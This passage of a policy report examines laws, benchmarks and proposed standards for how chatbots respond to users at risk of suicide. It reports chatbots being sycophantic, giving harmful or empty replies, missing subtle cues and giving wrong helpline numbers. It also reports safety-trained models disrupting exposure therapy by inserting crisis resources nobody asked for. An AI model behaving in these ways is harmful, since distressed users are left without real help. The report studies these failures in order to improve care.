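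Nevada's AB 406, in force since 1 July 2025, is similar. It prohibits companies from offering AI systems designed to provide professional mental or behavioural health care, and from claiming that a system can provide it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). Professionals may not use AI to provide such care directly to a patient. Companies face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation, according to *AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide from the state's social workers' association, NASW Nevada. The ban on claims addresses a real hazard, since a user who believes a chatbot is a qualified therapist may see no need to find a human one. But it doesn't regulate how an ordinary chatbot replies to someone in crisis.

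Utah allows mental-health chatbots but regulates how companies run them under HB 452, which took effect on 7 May 2025, according to the National Law Review. A chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user can start, and the law restricts advertising and the sharing of users' data. AGORA's *Utah HB 452* (2025) describes an affirmative defence, or legal protection, for companies that follow a detailed written policy, which must include a protocol for responding to an acute risk of physical harm. The law therefore encourages crisis planning without directly requiring it. It also explicitly permits a chatbot to recommend a therapist, but doesn't oblige it to.

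| Law | In force | Missed signal | Inadequate response | Failed handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | No explicit duty to detect | Protocol against harmful content | Referral to a crisis service |
| Adam's Law (under 18) | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Risk assessment, but no set standard | Reasonable measures against encouraging suicide or secrecy | Referral, plus a parent alert or direct helpline access |
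| New York | 5 November 2025 | Reasonable efforts to detect | Must "address" risk, without details | Referral to a crisis service |
| Illinois | 1 August 2025 | Not covered | Bans AI therapy | Not covered |
| Nevada | 1 July 2025 | Not covered | Bans AI therapy and claims to offer it | Not covered |
| Utah | 7 May 2025 | Through an optional policy | Through an optional policy | Referral allowed, not required |

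None of these laws clearly requires a chatbot to ask a user about suicide, the step chatbots most often omit in benchmarks. They also don't require anyone to check afterwards that an adult user reached help. According to a California State Assembly analysis, another bill, the PAUSE Act, would require companion chatbots to have a system for handling "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. Dana's hints about the dog and her sister might not meet that definition.

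The lawsuits by attorneys general don't test these statutes, because none of the states that sued OpenAI is in the table.

### Federal action

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The FTC can use what it learns to support later enforcement, but the inquiry does not require companies to detect a crisis or refer anyone to help. It might be most useful for the evidence it collects, since the companies hold error rates and internal tests that outsiders rarely get.

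Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks and punish companies whose chatbots encourage suicide. The penalties would address one of the worst kinds of inadequate response, but not missed signals or failed handoffs. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

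Some federal politicians would prefer a single national rule to many state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation to override such laws, with an exception for child safety.

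An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. If Congress followed the order's proposal, Adam's Law would be relatively safe from preemption because it protects children, while New York's law and the crisis protocol in SB 243 would be more exposed because they also cover adults. An exception only for rules protecting children would leave out people like Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, and Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36.

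### The European Union and the United Kingdom

American state laws protect users in those states, so they would not have helped Dana in Leeds. The European Union and the United Kingdom both treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which leaves much the same gap as in the United States. A clinic's therapy chatbot would probably need to meet device rules, but a general-purpose chatbot that a patient used in the same way would not.

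Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might apply to a companion chatbot that deepened a distressed teenager's dependence on it. Since August 2026, the act has also required companies to make sure people know they are interacting with AI. Neither rule specifically requires a chatbot to recognise suicidal thoughts or give a helpline number.

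In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires social platforms and search services to deal with content that encourages or assists suicide. Ofcom, the regulator, says the act covers a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share its output with one another. A private conversation with a chatbot that does neither may fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap. Even then, rules about illegal content would cover a reply that encouraged Dana to end her life but not one that polished her advertisement. They would also do little to stop a chatbot from giving the 988 number to someone in Leeds, where it is useless, because doing so is not illegal.

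### Objections to the state laws

*California's next AI chatbots fight* (Axios, 2025) reported critics' argument that SB 243's vague definition of a companion chatbot invites disputes. The criticism is fair, because a company can't plan properly if it doesn't know whether the law covers its product. The duties are also vague. New York requires "reasonable" efforts without defining them, and thoughtful people could disagree over whether Dana's remark about her sister's family should trigger anything.

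A more precise statute that listed the phrases a chatbot must detect would let companies ignore everything else, and the list would soon be out of date. Courts apply broad standards such as reasonable care in many other fields, often using expert evidence. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a non-exhaustive list of examples, including indirect ones. Tom Pickett, chief executive of Headspace, which has its own mental-health chatbot, told Axios that SB 243 strikes a "reasonable balance" and might raise standards elsewhere.

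A stronger criticism is that these laws encourage companies to display a crisis banner more than to provide good care. An outsider can easily check that a product shows the 988 number, but finding out whether the chatbot asked the right question takes clinicians and many conversations. A cautious company might therefore show the number after every sad remark and train the model to say as little as possible. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues disliked that kind of generic reply.

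Treating compliance as proof of good care is dangerous, but a required banner can still correct real failures. About a week after SB 243 took effect, the Mount Sinai team found that ChatGPT Health's banner was unreliable. If the product counts as a companion chatbot, California could have asked why its protocol worked so poorly. The law also describes the referral as one part of a protocol, "including, but not limited to", so a company can do more.

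Critics of the Illinois and Nevada laws say they take help away from people who have no alternative. The Reason Foundation argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that Nevada could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. There is still little evidence that such chatbots are safe and effective without staff monitoring. Supporters of the laws can also point out that both states already bar unlicensed people from selling therapy.

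But the critics are right that the bans don't stop people from confiding in chatbots. Someone in Chicago who loses access to a purpose-built chatbot with its own classifier and banner can open a general-purpose one, and may be no safer. Whether they are worse off depends on the product they lose. The audit of Ash was reassuring, but Common Sense Media found that therapy apps were often no safer than general-purpose chatbots. A ban removes both good and bad products, while Utah's approach could preserve more of the good ones, as long as someone checks whether companies follow their written policies.

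Cost could also reduce access by driving small companies out of the market. The American Innovators Network made that argument against AB 2023, a companion bill to Adam's Law, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Children's Advocacy Institute objected that the same bill did too little for children. Exempting smaller companies from the audits in Adam's Law addresses the objection about cost but gives less protection to children who use those companies' companion apps, which are not necessarily safer than those of larger companies.

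Companies may also argue that these laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Character Technologies raised that defence in the Garcia case, and in May 2025 the judge declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The settlement left the question open. If the output is protected speech, a state would need a strong justification for restricting what a chatbot can write about suicide, including in fiction or political debate.

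Crisis notices are probably easier to defend. The Supreme Court has let states require businesses to disclose facts that nobody seriously disputes, though it ruled against California in 2018 over notices in pregnancy centres. A helpline number is clearly factual. The rules in Adam's Law against chatbots flattering children excessively or claiming to be conscious are legally riskier, because they reach far into ordinary conversation. The law's provisions are severable, so a court could strike down the rule on flattery and leave the crisis protocol in force.

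## What standard a chatbot should meet

State laws tell companies to have a crisis protocol, but they don't say how well a chatbot has to respond. Medicine has a stricter tradition, in which a manufacturer must show that a drug or a high-risk device is safe enough before patients use it. The argument for treating chatbots the same way has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People at risk of suicide use chatbots.
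2. Researchers have documented cases in which chatbots fail such people.
3. Companies could prevent some of these failures.
4. Companies don't have enough reason to prevent them without outside pressure.
5. Companies should therefore have to show that a chatbot is safe before they release it.

### Does the argument work?

Even if OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million people a week is wrong by half, it still shows that people at risk use chatbots. But people in distress use search engines too. *The Goldilocks Zone* (Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that most people hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour had searched online about mental health in the preceding weeks. Nobody requires companies to prove that their search engines are safe before people use them, so use by people at risk can't by itself justify a special standard for chatbots. A better justification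 is that a chatbot writes its own replies and may talk to the same person for months, and its maker trains it to respond to distress.

The evidence of failure is also strong. In May 2026 the company mpathic reported that chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. "Almost all the models struggled with more nuanced risk signals," its co-founder Danielle Schlosser said in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which trained testers tried to provoke failures in a small Gemini model. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of the conversations, most often sycophancy.

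A strict rule is harder to justify if failures and the injuries they cause are both rare. Failures certainly happen, and testers who look for them will find them, but it is much less certain how often they happen in ordinary use or injure anyone. The audit of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues found very few failures in real use, though it provides little evidence about general-purpose products.

Rein and colleagues argue that the largest shortfalls, such as weak de-escalation, are preventable because at least one released model already does much better. This shows that a developer can build the behaviour, but it may have drawbacks. The leading model's replies were unusually long, and a change that improves one kind of reply can make another worse. Some failures are much simpler and need no new research to fix. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study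 finds* reports that ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated helpline number instead of 988, although callers would probably have got through because the old number still connects to the same service.

The premise about companies' motives is the most contested. Companies already face lawsuits and bad publicity, and their newer models are much safer than GPT-4o was. But Saltz and Leibowicz write that AI companies work largely in isolation because legal and competitive worries limit what they share, and that product teams may have goals, such as keeping a conversation going, that conflict with the user's safety. Customers can't fix this by switching products, because hardly anyone compares how chatbots respond to a crisis before they are in one.

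Companies probably have a stronger incentive to prevent harmful replies than to make sure chatbots provide the help users need. A reply that encourages suicide can lead to a lawsuit, while a failure to ask a question usually goes unnoticed. Van Meter and colleagues found signs of this imbalance in 2024. Of 150 chatbot replies to suicide-related searches, 79% were supportive, but only 4% included anything from proven methods of suicide prevention. The researchers suggest that fear of liability may be one reason, since American law protects search engines from liability for other people's content but may not protect a company whose chatbot writes its own. Two years later, DistressBench similarly found that models did well at avoiding harm but badly at de-escalation. Outside pressure is therefore most useful against omissions, and a rule that punished only harmful content could make them more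 common.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless waiting for proof does less harm than releasing the product and correcting it. Suppose the current version of a chatbot gives a bad reply to 2% of 1.2 million at-risk users each week, and a new version would do so for 1%. Each week of delay would then leave 12,000 more people with a bad reply. If the rate for the new version would instead be 3%, each week of delay would spare 12,000 people. The company can't know which is true until it has tested the new version.

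The argument therefore supports a short period of testing in which a new version must do at least as well as the one it replaces, but not a requirement to prove complete safety, which no number of tests can do. A new product has no earlier version, so its maker has to compare it with something else.

### What to compare a chatbot with

Suppose that when Dana wrote that she had been thinking about ending her life, the chatbot had mentioned suicide directly, responded with sympathy and given her the number for Samaritans, but had not asked whether she was safe that night. Whether this reply is good enough depends on the standard used to judge it.

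| Yardstick | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect response | Fails | It omits several useful steps |
| A trained clinician | Fails | It doesn't assess the danger, make a safety plan or arrange follow-up |
| A crisis-line worker | Fails | It doesn't ask whether she is safe or stay with her |
| A search engine | Passes | It gives a number that works in Leeds, with some kindness |
| No help at all | Probably passes | It gives her a route to help, unless she would otherwise have rung her sister |

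Measuring chatbots against a perfect score helps find their weaknesses, but a perfect score is a poor pass mark because even clinicians did not reach it. The replies they wrote for DistressBench, with the scoring criteria in front of them, fell slightly short of 100%.

Clinicians' performance seems a more realistic standard, but whether a chatbot meets it depends on the task. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) gave three chatbots a test that many professionals have taken. It presents 24 remarks from patients with depression or suicidal thoughts, each followed by two possible replies from a clinician. The test-taker rates each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the sum of the gaps between these ratings and those of a panel of suicide experts, so rating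 a reply +2 when the experts gave it −1 adds 3 points. Lower scores are better, and the lowest possible is 12.9.

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| American counsellors after suicide training | 41.0 |
| American doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Experienced Belgian crisis-line volunteers | 47.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
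| American counsellors before training | 54.7 |
| Italian psychiatrists | 55.7 |

Claude did better than every professional group in the comparison, and ChatGPT did about as well as the doctoral students. But the human scores come from separate studies, some of them decades old, in five countries. General practitioners scored 51.1 in Belgium and 91.1 in Italy, which suggests that differences between the studies matter as much as differences between professions. The chatbots also rated replies too favourably. ChatGPT rated 40 of the 48 more favourably than the experts did, which is worrying because a chatbot has to judge its own replies.

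Rating a reply is easier than writing one, as McBain and colleagues acknowledge. When Moore and colleagues asked therapists and chatbots to respond to patients' messages, the therapists did better than every chatbot. Both tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so we can't use either to rank current chatbots against clinicians. But they show that a company could truthfully advertise that its chatbot "outperforms psychiatrists" based on a test in which it never spoke to a patient.

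Crisis-line workers are a more practical benchmark because they also help strangers at short notice, often by text. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* cites a large study of a national helpline in which almost 70% of chat users found the service helpful and 45% felt less suicidal afterwards. Many people therefore feel no better after human crisis support, and it would be unfair to demand more of a chatbot. A chatbot company could ask willing users the same two questions, but it would have to interpret the answers carefully because people who contact a helpline have already decided to seek help.

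Matching a search engine is a much lower standard, though chatbots have not always met it. In 2024, Van Meter and colleagues entered ten suicide-related searches into five AI tools, three times each. Some of the searches came from people who were later hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Only 24% of the replies gave a helpline number, which search engines typically show. Gemini gave one in 29 of 30 replies, but ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-4 gave none in their combined 90 replies. Eight replies, all from Bing Copilot, contained harmful content, mostly in links to other websites. The other tools were more cautious than the search engines the team had tested earlier.

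By September 2026, nearly every chatbot that Nepal and colleagues tested gave a referral after an explicit disclosure, so most now match a search engine in that respect. But a comparison with search engines doesn't show whether a chatbot should have understood Dana's request about the dog.

Insel prefers to ask whether chatbots make things better or worse overall. He cites a somewhat dated national report, which found that about half of those who die by suicide were being treated for a mental illness, so human care misses people too. If a user has nobody else, even a mediocre reply may be an improvement. But Sophie Rottenberg had a therapist, parents and a best friend. For someone like her, the chatbot should be compared with what those people might have done if she had confided in them, and nobody knows how often chatbots take the place of such people. A chatbot that discourages a user from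 talking to other people can fail even the lowest standard in the table.

### Four positions on what to do

Illinois and Nevada have chosen to keep chatbots out of therapy. Patryk Piotrowski, a professor at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland, takes a milder view in the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. He thinks chatbots should screen people for risk, teach them about mental health and send anyone in danger to a specialist. He suggests that patients might eventually talk to a chatbot between sessions while their therapist receives summaries and alerts, though Illinois law could prevent this. Neither the state laws nor Piotrowski's proposals do much for people who confide in a chatbot that isn't offered as therapy.

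Elbarbary and colleagues want independent clinical validation to be mandatory before public release, along with clinician oversight and links to crisis services. They don't specify a regulator, but the closest existing system is medical-device licensing. They argue that careful clinical design matters more than the underlying technology. Their best evidence is a pilot trial in which a purpose-built chatbot helped emergency departments deliver recommended care to suicidal patients. But those patients were in hospital with staff nearby, so the trial doesn't show that design alone makes a chatbot safe at home.

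Licensing suits a product with one medical purpose better than a general-purpose chatbot, which changes every few weeks and is also used for nonmedical tasks such as preparing tax returns. If a regulator had to approve each version, users might wait months for a better one.

A minimum safety standard would apply to every general-purpose chatbot without treating it as a medical device. Rein and colleagues support such a standard, arguing that deployment should require chatbots to de-escalate and direct users to suitable resources. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) gives the best reason for a regulator to word the standard carefully. In one established treatment, a patient deliberately revisits a frightening memory with a therapist's guidance. Models trained to be helpful and safe disrupted such exercises by calming the patient or inserting crisis resources. This is a serious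 problem for a clinical chatbot but a minor one for a general-purpose chatbot that has no treatment plan to follow. The standard could let a clinical service depart from the usual reply when a named clinician has approved the exception.

Insel expects today's models to be the worst that people will ever use, and thinks chatbots could become the "front door" to the mental health system. He also wants safeguards, with chatbots connecting users to crisis services and alerting a human when the danger is high. But models don't improve automatically. In one of the tests by Stamatis and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave harmful responses more than three times as often as GPT-5. A company can learn from people's use of its chatbot only if it finds and records the chatbot's failures.

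Patient-safety organisations have begun to treat chatbots as a hazard. ECRI, an independent American nonprofit, put the misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, ahead of a sudden loss of access to electronic records. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* gives examples that include wrong diagnoses, unnecessary tests and dangerous advice about where to place an electrode during surgery, but none that concern suicide. ECRI tested only widely available chatbots and left out products designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*.

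ECRI's specialists choose the hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and their own tests, so ranking first doesn't mean chatbots injure the most people. The ranking is good evidence that safety experts are worried about unregulated chatbots, but weak evidence about suicide risk in particular. ECRI's advice also suits hospitals better than people in crisis, because ECRI tells users to check a chatbot's answers with a knowledgeable source, which Dana would have struggled to find at midnight.

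Saltz and Leibowicz call for collective action by AI companies, clinicians, policymakers and people who have been suicidal. More than 50 people met at OpenAI's New York offices in March 2026 to discuss this approach. They broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to grade their own systems against their own criteria. They wanted shared benchmarks, common practices for responding to a crisis and a trusted third party to store sensitive conversations for researchers. They also said the warm handoff was a largely unsolved problem. The group did not set out to address enforcement or liability, so a company could ignore the resulting standards if it disliked them, but the group's work could still give regulators a standard to enforce.

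### A standard for each kind of chatbot

These positions are easier to reconcile if the requirements depend on what a company offers. A general-purpose chatbot should do at least what a trained layperson would do, which is to notice signs of suicide risk, ask about suicide and help the user reach someone. A company that offers mental-health support should meet a higher standard, and a clinic should meet a higher one still.

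| | General-purpose | Companion | Purpose-built | Clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Trained layperson | Trained layperson who knows the user | Crisis-line worker | Clinician |
| Tests before release | Hints, disclosures and practical requests | The same, plus simulated use over weeks | The same, plus a supervised trial that includes people with suicidal thoughts | A trial in the service that will use it |
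| Handoff | Working local helpline and other options | The same, plus support for the user's other relationships | Live transfer to trained staff or a crisis line | Care team, with cover at night |
| Outside audit | Every year | Every year | Before launch and every year | Part of the health service's safety reviews |
| Person responsible | Executive who can stop a release | Executive who can stop a release | Senior clinician who can stop a release | Named clinician in the service |

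A company that builds a product on someone else's model would have to meet the standard for the product it sells. Companies with more users should also check more conversations after release, because a rare failure in ChatGPT can affect more people than a common one in a small app.

A chatbot should be tested as the finished product people use. Tests of the language model alone could not have revealed that ChatGPT Health's banner was unreliable. Cantor and colleagues warn against assuming that a model which is safe in one company's app will be safe in another's. Testing a finished app is practical. Their software typed 15,000 questions into five chatbots' public websites, and a manual check of 330 responses gave almost identical results. Such testing mainly requires engineers' time, plus clinicians' time to check the scoring.

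**Retesting after updates.** Harmful responses rose sharply from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, so a pass for one version shouldn't carry over to the next. A company should also retest when it changes the chatbot's instructions, filters or banner. A run of VERA-MH costs about $220, so a company could run a test of that size after every significant change and save a full clinical review for new models. Delay is a bigger drawback than the price, because testing could keep an improvement from users for days or weeks. A company should be able to fix an urgent fault at once and complete the tests afterwards.

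When a chatbot refers someone to a crisis line, the referral should work. Chatbots have given people outdated numbers and numbers for the wrong country. Staff can easily check every number in the countries where the product is available, and should do so regularly. It is harder to find out whether anyone gets help. Insel notes that there is little evidence that showing a crisis line works. In the only study of uptake he knows of, about a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody verified whether they called. Companies could ask users later, with their consent, whether they reached someone.

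A purpose-built chatbot with its own crisis staff would need four or five full-time employees to keep one person on duty at all times. If each cost $80,000 a year, the total would be $320,000 to $400,000. Small companies could share a service or pay a crisis line to take their transfers. The user also loses some privacy with any transfer or alert.

A chatbot should undergo outside audits. OpenAI disclosed the delay in ChatGPT's parental alerts only after the Youth AI Safety Institute had tested them. In Mount Sinai's announcement of the ChatGPT Health study, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School said that "independent evaluation should be routine, not optional." If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on 600 randomly chosen conversations, the review would take 200 hours and cost $20,000 at $100 an hour. Auditors would need access to private conversations, which requires consent or careful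 removal of personal details. For simulated tests, they could follow Rein and colleagues, who keep half of DistressBench's conversations secret and use them to score models on request. The secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

Each product should have one named person who receives reports of problems, can stop a release and has to explain the decision afterwards. When Claude Fable 5 returned empty replies to people in simulated crises, Rein and colleagues couldn't tell which company's filter was responsible. A user would have had even less chance of finding out whom to tell. The role costs little in salary, but it exposes that person to blame, and the company could use them as a scapegoat. To prevent that, the company should record any decision to overrule them.

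### Reporting failures after release

Drug trials are usually too small to detect rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 15 days to report a serious side effect that the drug's label doesn't mention. A device maker generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its product may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that injured nobody if the same fault could cause a death or serious injury next time.

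These reports don't require proof that the product caused the event. Regulators look for patterns in them and investigate any that seem unusual. The system has well-known weaknesses. Many events go unreported, publicity can cause a sudden rise in reports, and regulators often don't know exactly how many people used the product.

Chatbot companies could avoid some of these problems because they know how many people use their products and often still have the conversations. If Dana complained that 988 didn't work in Leeds, the company could search its records for other British users who had been given the same number, including those who never complained.

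A useful system would require companies to report three kinds of event promptly:

- a death or serious self-harm that they learn of, if the user had discussed suicide with the chatbot
- a reply that encouraged or assisted suicide, even if no one is known to have come to harm
- a safeguard that stopped working, such as a missing banner or an alert that never arrived

Companies could report less serious failures in regular totals, along with the number of conversations they checked. Without that number, a company that looked harder for failures would appear more dangerous than one that didn't look for them.

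Companies learn of few user deaths on their own, so families, clinicians, coroners and crisis lines would need a way to report them too. Many of the reported deaths would be unrelated to the chatbot, since some users will die by suicide whatever it writes. A report should therefore lead to an investigation before anyone assigns blame.

Companies now publish much less. OpenAI has released test scores for new models, counts of governments' requests for data and an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. From July 2027, California will collect the number of crisis referrals that companion chatbots make. These figures don't describe individual failures or what a company did about them. Saltz and Leibowicz found that most leading AI companies had public policies on suicide and self-harm in early 2026, but were less consistent about documenting how they detect risk and measure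 success. They also mention a Wikipedia page that lists deaths linked to chatbots. Such a list depends on published accounts, so it leaves out near misses and deaths that families keep private.

Reporting would take up companies' staff time and expose them to lawsuits, which gives them a reason to look less closely. US federal law partly solves this problem for hospitals by keeping out of court much of the safety analysis they send to certified patient safety organisations, including one run by ECRI. It doesn't give the original medical records this protection. Lawmakers could treat chatbots the same way, by protecting a company's analysis of what went wrong while leaving the conversation available to the user or a bereaved family.
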